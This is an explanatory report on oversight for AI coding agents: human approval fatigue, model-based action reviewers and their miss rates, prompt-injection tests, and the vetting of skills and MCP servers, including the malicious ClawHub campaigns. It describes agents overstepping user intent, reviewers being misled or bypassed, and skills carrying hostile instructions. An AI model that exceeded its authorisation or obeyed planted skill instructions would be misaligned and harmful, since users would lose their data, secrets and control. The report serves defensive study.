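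Developers who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Code review cannot make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a secret without leaving any trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions without close review. The survey relies on self-reports from a sample that was not designed to be representative, and it cannot show why awareness and lax approval go together. Heavy users may be both more aware of security problems and more lax about approvals.

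Experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which summarises Anthropic's study of millions of interactions with its products. These users may be sensibly switching from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in. This does not help with an action that finishes before anyone reacts, such as sending a file. Growing trust is not the only possible cause of the change. The study's text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that the default settings then required manual approval, so some users may just have been adjusting the product to preferences they already had.

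Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. A product that infers what users want from repeated approvals could therefore count approvals given out of tiredness as consent.

### How many harmful actions get through?

A small calculation shows how the number of prompts and the loss of attention combine. Suppose one prompt in 100 asks for something harmful, and users catch 17% of harmful requests during the first 50 prompts of a session and 5% after that. The catch rates are from Anthropic's experiment. The one-in-100 rate and the sudden drop after prompt 50 are assumptions that keep the arithmetic easy, and real attention would fade more gradually.

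In 100 sessions of 200 prompts each, 200 requests are harmful. Fifty of them fall within the first 50 prompts of a session, and users approve 83% of those, or 41.5. The other 150 come later, and users approve 95% of those, or 142.5. Users therefore approve 184 of the 200 harmful requests.

| Prompts per session | Harmful requests in 100 sessions | Approved, with falling attention | Approved, if users always caught 17% |
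|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 42 | 42 |
| 100 | 100 | 89 | 83 |
| 200 | 200 | 184 | 166 |
| 400 | 400 | 374 | 332 |

With 200 prompts per session, fatigue accounts for only 18 of the 184 harmful requests that users approve, because users miss most harmful requests even when fresh. If a better rule set cut each session to 50 prompts by removing only harmless ones, users would still approve 166 of the 200 harmful requests, assuming they caught 17%.

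Asking less often therefore helps only a little unless people also get better at judging the requests they still see. If fewer and clearer prompts raised the catch rate to the roughly 60% implied by Yan's study, 80 harmful requests would get through. If harmful requests were 100 times rarer than assumed, every count would be 100 times smaller, but the same share would get through.

### A second model as the reviewer

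Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a model that reviews the agent's actions. It first applies the allow rules, which let matching actions skip review. The agent can also read files, search, and edit files inside the project without review, while shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools generally go to the reviewer. Auto mode ignores allow rules that would let arbitrary code run, such as one covering every Python command, because they would let the riskiest actions skip review.

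According to Anthropic, the reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision. It also removes tool outputs, which are the most likely source of hostile text. A separate check scans those outputs and warns the agent about suspected injections. Without the outputs, the reviewer sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. For example, if the agent cancels a job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in a query or made it up.

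The reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the action more carefully. It compares the action with more than twenty default block rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code and bypassing review. It then considers exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. For example, "clean up my branches" does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of branches, since the user may have meant only local copies.

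A blocked agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code hands the decisions back to a person, or ends the process if it is running without an interface.

In OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, Codex can act freely inside the sandbox, and a separate Codex agent reviews requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that this reviewer weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. The two roles are separate because the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat an approval as one more obstacle.

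Figures for 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use illustrate the effect. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer alternative, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times. However, OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that requests to let Codex operate other applications on the computer still go directly to the user instead of the reviewer.

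Both reviewers can approve risky actions that the user explicitly requested. However, Anthropic designed auto mode's reviewer never to approve "hard denies", such as sending secrets or code to an outside destination. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Auto mode became the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans in August 2026. From version 2.1.283, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in it on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A downloaded project cannot turn it on through its settings file, so whoever wrote the project cannot make that choice for the user.

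### How often the reviewing models are wrong

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake: blocking a harmless action (a false alarm) or letting a harmful one through (a miss). Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and found that it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests in a comparable internal sample. Users had approved those requests, but Auto-review may have been right to refuse some of them, so the remaining 0.9% is not strictly a false-alarm rate.

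The miss rates vary with the test set:

| Reviewer | Test set | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Auto mode | The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Auto mode, after hardening | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research | 7% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic cases of overstepping | 9.7% |
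| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections aimed at running code or leaking data | 0.7% |
| Auto-review | MonitoringBench, hard version | 3.9% |

These rows can't be used to rank the two products, because the companies used different cases and ran their tests in different months. Only the 17% figure comes from real overstepping, but it is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Auto-review's 0.7% miss rate depends on which attacks are counted. It rose to 9.8% when Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, although they say most of the additional misses were not serious.

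In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, it took "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of the code. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the real cases and blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted more misses to reduce interruptions.

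The model still does better than people in these comparisons. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the tester experiment. In the earlier calculation with 200 harmful requests, users would let through 184, while a reviewer that missed 11% would let through 22 and one that missed 17% would let through 34. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the sample contained only flagged sessions.

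Yan's study doesn't show the same advantage. The group with a model reviewer blocked slightly less overreach than the group that approved every action, though the difference is too small to mean much with 113 participants. Yan also reports that automated permission systems missed some escalations on AmPermBench, a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous prompts. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested auto mode in April, before the hardening that Anthropic described in August.

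The strongest claim for auto mode concerns prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review was 5.83%. But the reviewer accounts for little of Claude's result, since the latest Claude models had an average attack success rate of only 0.09% without it. The test also left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

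Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, wants more independent confirmation before accepting that the problem is solved. Crosley (2026), in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that the researcher Johann Rehberger later ran small samples of attacks and got past auto mode in three or four of every five runs. A result of zero on 72 scenarios is weak evidence about an attack that was not among them.

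### How much friction is worth it?

SlowMist wants daily use of OpenClaw to be "zero-friction", so its agent works without interruption until a command touches a red line. This is convenient, and there is also a good security argument for it. People who tire of prompts often remove the protection altogether, and a strict policy that users disable protects them less than a milder one they keep. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks. Nearly half of active command-line users had written their own allow rules for the shell, many of them broad enough to let almost any program run. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with `python`.

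Approval prompts also stop long tasks whenever nobody is there to answer. Anthropic says that users of auto mode on its Teams and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes for review. The figure comes from comparing people who adopted the feature with people who didn't, so auto mode may not have caused all of the difference.

The argument is weaker for people who read their prompts. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. The government agencies' rule on high-impact actions supports the same conclusion. A reviewing model can handle the routine prompts, and people can concentrate on the few actions where a mistake would cause serious harm. OpenAI similarly advises setting thresholds that let routine work continue while making unusual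 effects stand out.

Neither kind of reviewer can guarantee that something won't happen. OpenAI's warning against relying on advisory checks alone applies to its own Auto-review. As Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge, testers misled it into approving commands, and it never sees what an agent does inside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company combines Auto-review with a mandatory sandbox and a network policy that blocks some destinations outright. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, likewise recommended using the mode in isolated environments.

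OpenAI treats independent human approval as a stronger safeguard than a reviewing model. That is probably right for a finance officer who sees three unusual payments a week, but the tester experiment suggests that a reviewing model is the stronger safeguard when a developer is on the two-hundredth prompt of the day.

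## How is a tool or skill reviewed before installation?

A review before installation covers the whole tool while it is still easy to refuse. Approval prompts appear only after the tool is installed, and they show a person one action at a time. SlowMist has a five-step review procedure for people who run OpenClaw themselves. The joint government guidance and OpenAI's guide also cover what an organisation should record and control.

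### Why reading the code is not enough

The main part of a skill is usually a text file called `SKILL.md`, which tells the agent what to do. This invented example belongs to a skill named trip-notes, which turns booking emails into a calendar file:

```
name: trip-notes
description: Use for any message about dates, travel or email.

1. Find booking confirmations in the mailbox and save them in trip/inbox.
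2. Install the latest version of the tripcal package.
3. Run scripts/build.py to write trip/itinerary.ics.
```

Every line here affects what the agent does, although none of it is program code. The description determines when the agent uses the skill, and the second instruction puts new software on the computer. A code reviewer might check `build.py` carefully but treat `SKILL.md` as documentation. If the author then added a line to `SKILL.md` telling the agent to forward the bookings to a stranger, the agent could do so with its own mail tool, without any change to `build.py`.

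A skill runs with the agent's permissions, so a reviewer also has to consider everything the agent can reach, which may be far more than the skill needs. *ClawdPwned*, a study of malicious instructions in OpenClaw skills, lists credit card numbers and credentials for LinkedIn accounts and cryptocurrency wallets among the things a compromised skill could steal.

A skill can be risky even if it contains no code. huamu668's *OpenClaw Security Guide* is a repost of version 2.7 of SlowMist's guide as a skill on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills. The malware scanner VirusTotal rated it benign, but ClawHub's own review rated it suspicious, with medium confidence. Under its instructions, an agent with root rights would set up a nightly job that copies the agent's data, including the folders for credentials and identity data, to a private online repository. This looks careless rather than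 malicious, but it could still send the owner's secrets off the machine. The review advised owners to remove those folders from the backup and to check that the text really came from SlowMist.

### SlowMist's inspection, step by step

Version 2.7 of the protocol, as huamu668 reproduces it, applies to every new skill, MCP server or other third-party tool.

**1. The reviewer lists the files.** For a skill on ClawHub, this takes one command. The reviewer can then check every file against the skill's stated purpose and ask about any that doesn't fit. The reviewer should also ask about unusually large files, because Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found a malicious skill that was too large for the marketplace's scanners to check properly.

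**2. The reviewer obtains the files without running them**, by copying them to a local folder and reading them there. Installing the package normally is unsuitable because many package installers run scripts during installation. Even unpacking an archive can be dangerous. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-28453* (2026), a malicious archive could write files outside its intended folder in OpenClaw before version 2026.2.14, and so possibly change settings or run code. A container without credentials is a safer place to unpack a stranger's skill than the agent's own workspace.

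**3. The reviewer reads every file, including the documentation.** SlowMist's protocol requires the reviewer to read each file and run a pattern search through plain-text files for hidden instructions to install software. ClawHub's *Skill Security Review*, a community skill for the same job, starts with `SKILL.md` and every executable file, and opens configuration files, archives and large files only as needed. This saves time on a big skill, but an agent can pick up a hostile instruction from a file that the reviewer skipped. SlowMist's fuller reading is better when the author is unknown.

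**4. The reviewer looks for warning signs.** The first column of this table lists the signs from SlowMist's protocol. Most of them also occur in legitimate software.

| Warning sign | What it can indicate | A harmless reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing network requests | The skill sends the owner's data to someone else | A weather skill has to contact a weather service |
| Reading environment variables | Theft of passwords and keys, which programs often keep there | The skill needs the key to its own service |
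| Writing to OpenClaw's own folder | Changes to the agent's settings, memory or other skills | The skill saves its preferences |
| Downloading a script and running it at once | Code runs that nobody has reviewed | A common installation shortcut |
| Encoded text | Hidden commands or addresses | An embedded image |
| Loading other modules | The harmful code is in another package | Most software reuses libraries |
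| Install instructions in the documentation | The agent fetches a malicious package itself | Ordinary setup notes |

A skill's wording can contain warning signs. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, a scanner, flagged huamu668's repost because phrases as broad as "security audit" activate it, so an agent could start following its high-privilege instructions in an unrelated conversation. A review on OpenClaw's skill hub rated another security skill, SecureClaw, critical because it tells the agent to follow its 15 rules "always". One rule makes the agent stop all work if a certain file exists. An owner might well want this emergency stop, but anyone else who can create the file can also stop the agent.

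Warning signs are worth investigating, but some have a good explanation. An analysis on ramimac.me describes a scanner that reported 118 findings in a prompt injection detection tool because the tool contains the attack patterns it searches for.

Version 2.8 of the *openclaw-security-practice-guide* adds detection of secondary downloads, warnings about high-risk file types and a procedure for escalating doubtful cases. A secondary download is anything a skill fetches later, such as a package, a program or more instructions. Its content can change after the review, so checking the current copy is not enough. The skill directory skills.sh flagged this problem in a skill that tells the agent to fetch SlowMist's guide from GitHub and load its rules. Anyone who gained control of the repository could change the agent's rules without touching the skill, even though the guide itself is well meant.

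skills.sh gave that finding only a medium rating. Its critical rating went to links to downloadable scripts in the same skill. In what appears to be the same text, Remote OpenClaw's *OpenClaw Security Hardening*, those links occur in examples of commands that the agent should stop. The medium finding is therefore the more serious one, which a reviewer could learn only by reading the surrounding text.

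File types matter because a reviewer can't read compiled programs as text and has to unpack archives before seeing what they contain. If a small skill includes a compiled program without its source, a sensible reviewer will ask for the source or refuse the skill.

**5. Report to a person and wait.** The agent reports its findings, and nobody may use the tool until a person confirms. SlowMist also publishes a separate review skill that fixes the form of this report: source, file inventory, code audit and rating. It has four ratings:

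- **Low** is for information-only material from a known, trusted source. The agent may proceed if the user asks.
- **Medium** is for limited tools from known sources, and calls for a full report.
- **High** covers tools that involve credentials, money or system changes, or that come from unknown sources. A person must approve them.
- **Reject** is for confirmed malice, known attack patterns or an unacceptable design.

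When in doubt, the agent should choose the higher rating. The review skill sorts sources into five levels of trust, from official project organisations down to new accounts with no record. SlowMist lists itself as an example at the second level. Download numbers and GitHub stars carry less weight. The agent examines trusted sources less closely but still completes every step.

This review has the same weakness as the red lines, because the agent does the judging and a hostile skill could persuade it to report that all is well. SlowMist acknowledges in the protocol's known limitations that complex documents can get past the checks, and calls human common sense and a second confirmation the last line of defence. It also advises users of weak models to inspect skills by hand. Another precaution is to have a separate model with no tools or credentials read the files. An attack could still falsify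 that model's report, but it couldn't make the model send or delete anything.

### What an organisation adds

A company can't depend on every employee reading every file. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, non-technical staff can add skills on Anthropic's claude.ai site with one click, and no central registry records the additions. The Alliance argues that companies should start with an inventory, because they cannot scan, restrict or respond to skills they do not know about.

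The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions, and regularly verify that these are secure. They also recommend a trusted registry of third-party components. OpenAI advises recording each capability's owner, origin and expected effect, and which deployments may use it. A gateway can then keep unknown tools out of production, even if an agent discovers them and tries to call them. OpenAI also recommends an emergency way to switch off a risky capability.

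Reviewers can compare a tool's expected effect with the access it requests. In one of the government agencies' scenarios, an organisation adds a third-party scheduling component to an agent that handles support tickets, and gives the component broad access without thoroughly reviewing its privileges. An attacker who compromises the component then reaches account-management functions, and from there the agents that handle billing and refunds. If the registry had listed the component's expected effect as "finds free appointment times", a reviewer would have had a clear reason to question the broad access.

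Provenance is the record of where a component came from and how it was built. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key released exactly these files. Both make it harder to pass off a malicious copy as the real product, but neither shows that the files are harmless, since a dishonest author can sign malware and a thief can sign with a stolen key. The government guidance refers developers to SLSA, a framework for protecting software from tampering on its way from source to user. Skill registries have no code signing or provenance tracking, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, so a reviewer may have to trace a skill back to its author by hand.

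A software bill of materials lists the components in a product and their versions. The agencies recommend consulting CISA's documents on these lists when buying agent systems, and OpenAI mentions OWASP's version for AI systems. The list is most useful after approval. For example, after the backdoored LiteLLM release, a company with complete lists could have searched them for the affected version instead of asking every team. But a reviewer can't learn from a list of packages what the instructions in `SKILL.md` make the agent do.

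The guides differ on which skills to allow. Kunpeng's *Manage Skills Supply Chain and Install Only Officially Maintained Built-in Skills*, documentation from Huawei's server business, sets the strictest policy. It also calls unofficial mirror sites the primary source of malicious skills. However, Unit 42 found malicious skills on ClawHub, the official marketplace, so avoiding mirrors is not enough. OpenAI prefers skills that the user's organisation owns, with known reviewers and dependencies, to uncurated downloads. SlowMist's readers keep adding skills, so they have to rely more on inspection.

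OpenAI says scanning can help but does not replace provenance or runtime controls. One reason is that a scan may only read the files. *SlowMist Agent Security* (2026), a ClawHub page, gives the review skill a passing result and notes that ClawHub's scanner, ClawScan, does not execute skills.

### Reviewing an MCP server

Some MCP servers run on the owner's computer. If the code is available, the owner can inspect it in the same five steps as a skill. Other servers run on their provider's machines, and the agent receives only the tools' names, descriptions and input formats. The code behind a remote payment tool, for example, might be carelessly written or malicious, and the owner cannot read it.

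The review then has to focus on the provider and on what the server receives. SlowMist's report template for services covers the provider, permissions, data flow and a rating. OpenAI suggests asking outside vendors for threat models and past security audits. These documents are useful evidence, but they describe the service at one point in time, and the vendor has an interest in looking good. A reviewer can also connect the server to a test account with invented data and check whether each tool works as described.

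OpenAI notes that a familiar service can offer actions with different risks, such as searching support tickets, changing records, sending data outside the company and administering the service. A review should therefore approve a server's tools one by one. For example, a company might allow ticket search on the first day and keep deletion blocked.

Tool descriptions need the same attention as `SKILL.md`, because they become part of the model's input. The government agencies recommend a standard format that avoids persuasive language. In that format, "the fastest and most trusted way to pay" would become "pays an invoice to an approved vendor".

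The settings that connect an agent to a server need checking even when reviewers can't read the server's code. A checklist on git.cynarski.dev includes checks for passwords or keys written into the settings file, dangerous commands, servers missing from the approved list and versions set to "latest". If the version is set to "latest", a restart could bring in a release that nobody has reviewed.

### When does an approval expire?

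SlowMist requires a new inspection when a skill changes, when OpenClaw is updated, when a skill behaves abnormally, or when the nightly audit finds a fingerprint that doesn't match. An OpenClaw update matters because it may give an unchanged skill new tools or different defaults.

OpenAI also treats changes in what a tool can do as relevant to security, such as an update that gives a read-only connector the ability to write or adds a new destination for data. It wants the new actions blocked until the capability's owner has reviewed them. A changed description should also trigger a review, since it can lead the agent to use the same tool in new situations.

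Even a thorough review of a tool offers limited protection, because a later update can be malicious. According to roadmap.sh's *OpenClaw Security*, someone attacked the coding agent Cline in February 2026, stealing production secrets and using them to push malicious updates to around 4,000 developer systems.

Pinning is the usual defence. The owner fixes the exact version to install, so that a new release doesn't replace it automatically. A hash, or fingerprint, can then confirm that the files are still the reviewed ones. The hash function SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 characters, and even a tiny change produces a completely different string. The fingerprint of the word `hello` begins with `2cf24dba`, for example, and that of `Hello` with `185f8db3`. On Linux, an owner could record the fingerprints of trip-notes and check them later like this:

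```
find trip-notes -type f -exec sha256sum {} + > approved.sha256
sha256sum -c approved.sha256
```

The second command reports listed files that have changed or disappeared, but not added files, because it only checks the names on the list. SlowMist's nightly audit also detects added files because it makes a fresh list of fingerprints for all skills and MCP servers and compares it with the previous one. A change can still go unnoticed for about 24 hours between audits.

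Remote OpenClaw's rewrite of the guide uses MD5, an older hash function for which people can deliberately create two different files with the same fingerprint. An attacker could submit a harmless file for review and later swap in a malicious one. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind.

Comparing hashes also misses changes outside the recorded files. If trip-notes always installs the latest tripcal package, a later version of that package can be malicious while every file in the skill still matches. The owner has to pin the package and its dependencies separately. Comparing hashes also can't detect malicious code that was present at approval, and an attacker with root rights may be able to replace the approved list. Keeping a copy of the list somewhere the agent can't write makes that harder.

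docs.rs' *cc-audit 3.17.11* documents an open-source tool that can pin MCP servers' tool configurations and detect unauthorised changes. This could catch a new action or a rewritten description. But if a remote provider changed its code without changing the description, the customer would see no difference in the pinned configuration.

Legitimate upgrades also change files, so owners need a safe way to update the list. Remote OpenClaw's procedure makes a new list, shows how it differs from the old one and replaces the old list only after a person confirms. If the agent replaced the list automatically, it would also approve any malicious change that arrived with the upgrade.

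Pinning also holds back security fixes. An owner who pinned OpenClaw just before version 2026.2.14 would have kept the archive flaw. The government agencies ask for components that are up to date as well as approved, so someone has to review new versions promptly.

### One skill from request to decision

Suppose an owner wants to install trip-notes version 1.2.0. The author's account is new, which puts the skill at SlowMist's lowest level of trust. The reviewer lists four files: `SKILL.md`, `README.md`, `config.json` and `scripts/build.py`. The reviewer copies them into a container without credentials, then reads all four and the tripcal package.

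The script takes the saved booking emails, extracts dates and places, and writes a calendar file. It also adds a weather forecast for each city. Nothing in the files is encoded or compiled, but five points need a decision:

| Finding | Assessment | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The description covers "any message about dates, travel or email" | The agent would use the skill far too often | Limit it to requests for an itinerary |
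| `SKILL.md` installs the latest tripcal | A secondary download that can change after the review | Install the reviewed version and record its hash |
| `build.py` sends city names to a weather service | Fits the purpose, but reveals where the owner is going | Allow only that service's address |
| `build.py` reads a key from an environment variable | It uses only its own weather key | Give it no other secrets |
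| `README.md` recommends unrestricted shell access | The skill only needs to run one script | Refuse |

The skill is high risk on SlowMist's scale because it uses a credential and comes from an unknown source, so a person has to decide whether to install it. ClawHub's *Skill Security Review* offers three verdicts: allow, allow with guardrails, and reject. The reviewer recommends allowing this skill with guardrails, since every problem has a practical remedy.

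The owner edits the description and the install instruction in `SKILL.md`, then enforces the other limits outside that file by setting up a separate agent for travel. This agent can read the mailbox but not send mail, and can run only `build.py`. A sandbox restricts the script to the `trip` folder and the weather service's address. The owner records the fingerprints after making the edits because the original ones no longer match.

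In a company, the registry entry would name the travel manager as owner and give the source, the version and the hashes. It would list the expected effect as "reads booking emails, writes one calendar file, sends city names to the weather service".

The owner could have installed the skill as it was if it had not included the weather feature, the tripcal package, the broad description or the advice about shell access. The reviewer would have recommended rejecting it if `build.py` had sent whole emails to the weather service, or if tripcal had come only as a compiled program from an unknown site.

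Some months later, the author releases version 1.3.0, which can email the itinerary to fellow travellers. The pin keeps version 1.2.0 in place while the owner reviews the changes. The new feature needs permission to send mail, which would go to an agent that reads messages from strangers, and the owner can easily forward a calendar file by hand, so the owner rejects the update.

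## How common are malicious tools, and do scanners find them?

Reading four files by hand is practical for one skill, but Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 68,096 skills on ClawHub in mid-July 2026. Other users' opinions help little, since 78% of the skills listed in June had neither a star nor a comment, so most owners will rely on the marketplace's scanners. The usefulness of a scan result depends on how often the scanner is wrong and how common malicious skills are.

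### Koi's audit of ClawHub

*ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026), from the security company Koi, reports an audit of all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov ran the audit with his own OpenClaw agent and validated every finding. They identified 341 malicious skills, or 12%. The post doesn't explain how they picked out the candidates, so readers can't estimate from it how many malicious skills they missed.

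Of the 341 malicious skills, 335 appeared to belong to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. These skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube summarisers or ClawHub's own software under a misspelled name. Their instructions required the owner to first install an extra program, which stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Among the other six, a weather skill sent the agent's stored credentials to an outsider, and two market-search skills appeared to work normally while giving an attacker control of the computer.

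Koi sells protection against this kind of software, so it benefits from reporting a high count. But according to Unit 42, Trend Micro separately confirmed that skills on the marketplace were spreading the same password stealer.

By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number had more than doubled, but the share had fallen below 8% because the marketplace had grown faster. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites another analysis, which by 5 February had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, 677 of them to one account. Anyone with an account older than a week could publish for free. These counts therefore reflect how often a few attackers republished their work more than how many attackers there were. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found the same concentration in 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, 86.3% of which relied on a fake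 prerequisite like ClawHavoc's.

### Malicious, vulnerable and suspicious skills

Published estimates of how many skills are malicious, vulnerable or suspicious range from 0.16% to nearly half, mostly because the studies count different things. A malicious skill is one whose author means harm. A vulnerable skill contains a mistake that someone else could exploit, such as a password left in a file. A suspicious skill has only set off a scanner, and may be neither malicious nor vulnerable.

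Counts from the security company Snyk vary widely. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) cites its analysis of 3,984 skills, in which 36.8% had lesser security problems and 13.4% had critical ones. TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills* reports that 283 skills, about 7%, had critical flaws that exposed credentials. In its *Technical Report* (2026), Snyk says its staff confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand. They didn't have time to review everything the scanner flagged, and they counted republished copies separately, so the number of distinct attacks could be higher or lower.

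The most careful confirmation of malicious skills is in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 98,380 skills from two directories that index projects on GitHub, then used pattern rules and a language model to narrow these to 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys, and recorded what it read and where it sent data. They found signs of trouble in 762 skills. Two researchers reviewed those and agreed that 157 were malicious, and the directories later removed all 157.

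That is 0.16% of the collection, which Liu and colleagues call a lower bound. They also examined a sample of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed, and 93% of it contained triggers that never went off during the 60-second run. If every such trigger hid an attack, the malicious share would be about 4%. The true share is surely lower, since many harmless programs contain code that runs only in certain conditions, but the study doesn't show how much lower.

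Holzbauer and colleagues examined how many flagged skills have an innocent explanation. A skill that reads cloud passwords looks alarming on its own, but it makes sense in a project for managing cloud servers. They had a language model compare 2,887 flagged skills with the GitHub projects that contained them, and only 15 still looked suspicious. Two people checked a random sample of 18 projects and judged all of them benign.

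The 15 are out of the flagged skills, not all skills, and the sample left out ClawHub, where the known campaigns took place. The model also read only a few hundred lines of each project. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) searched 31,132 skills for vulnerabilities. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip company NVIDIA, released the marketplace's automated verdicts on 67,453 skills.

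| Study | Skills | Flagged | Confirmed malicious by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub, January 2026 | Not given | 341 (12%) |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132, December 2025 | 26.1% as vulnerable | Not the aim |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380, January 2026 | 4.4% as candidates | 157 (0.16%) |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 238,180, early 2026 | 3.8% to 41.9%, depending on the scanner | None of 18 projects checked |
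| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub, 31 May 2026 | 37.8% as suspicious, 0.3% as malicious | Not published |

Koi's 12% and the 0.16% from Liu and colleagues can both be right. Koi counted skills on one young marketplace while a single campaign was flooding it with malicious ones, whereas Liu and colleagues searched much larger directories of GitHub projects. Neither figure is the chance that the next skill an owner installs is malicious, because owners don't choose at random. The most popular tenth of ClawHub's skills received 47% of all downloads, according to Xiong and Zhang. But choosing popular skills offers little protection, because *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the ClawHavoc attackers inflated their download counts.

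Published counts for MCP servers mostly cover flaws in legitimate software. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) validated 24 vulnerabilities from 119 public records, and *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 across 45 servers. These figures show that MCP servers need patching, but they don't measure how many are malicious.

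### What each kind of scanner can see

Scanners for skills use four methods, and many products combine several of them.

| Method | What it examines | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Text and code, compared with a list of warning signs | Exposed keys, dangerous commands | Harmful instructions in unfamiliar words |
| Malware databases | Files and links, compared with known malware | Known password stealers and backdoors | New malware, and harm described in plain language |
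| Language-model review | Instructions, code and stated purpose | A skill that does more than it claims | Anything the model doesn't read or misjudges |
| Running in isolation | The skill's behaviour | Actual theft of planted credentials | Actions that wait for a later date or a particular user |

The methods rarely agree because they examine different things. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on ClawHub: a set of pattern rules; VirusTotal, a malware service that pools roughly 70 antivirus engines; and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which analyses what a skill's instructions would let an agent do. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 82% were flagged by only one. A marketplace that required two scanners to agree would have ignored all of those flags.

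The gap is widest among the 206 skills that ClawHub classified as malicious in its final verdicts. VirusTotal flagged 150 of them and SkillSpector flagged 14. But SkillSpector flagged three-quarters of the skills with a "suspicious" verdict, many of which are probably legitimate tools with broad access. A language model produced the final verdicts after receiving the scanners' results, so these figures partly reflect how it weighed each scanner and can't show which scanner is more accurate.

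### What ClawHub adopted after the audit

ClawHub began scanning every published skill with VirusTotal in February 2026, The Hacker News reported in *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). According to OpenClaw, ClawHub packs the skill into one file, computes its SHA-256 fingerprint and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If there is no earlier analysis, ClawHub uploads the whole package, and a language model called Code Insight reads it, starting from `SKILL.md`.

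ClawHub automatically approves skills that scan as benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones but keeps them available, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily. OpenClaw warned that scanning was "not a silver bullet", because a harmful instruction in ordinary language matches no virus signature, and told users that a clean scan doesn't make a skill safe.

Unit 42 tested that warning between February and May and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two delivered software that steals data from Macs. One of these had a "Pass" from the automated audit until mid-May, although it used the same kind of fake prerequisite as more than 300 ClawHavoc skills. Two others used agents in financial schemes, and the fifth was the oversized skill that evaded the scanners. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts.

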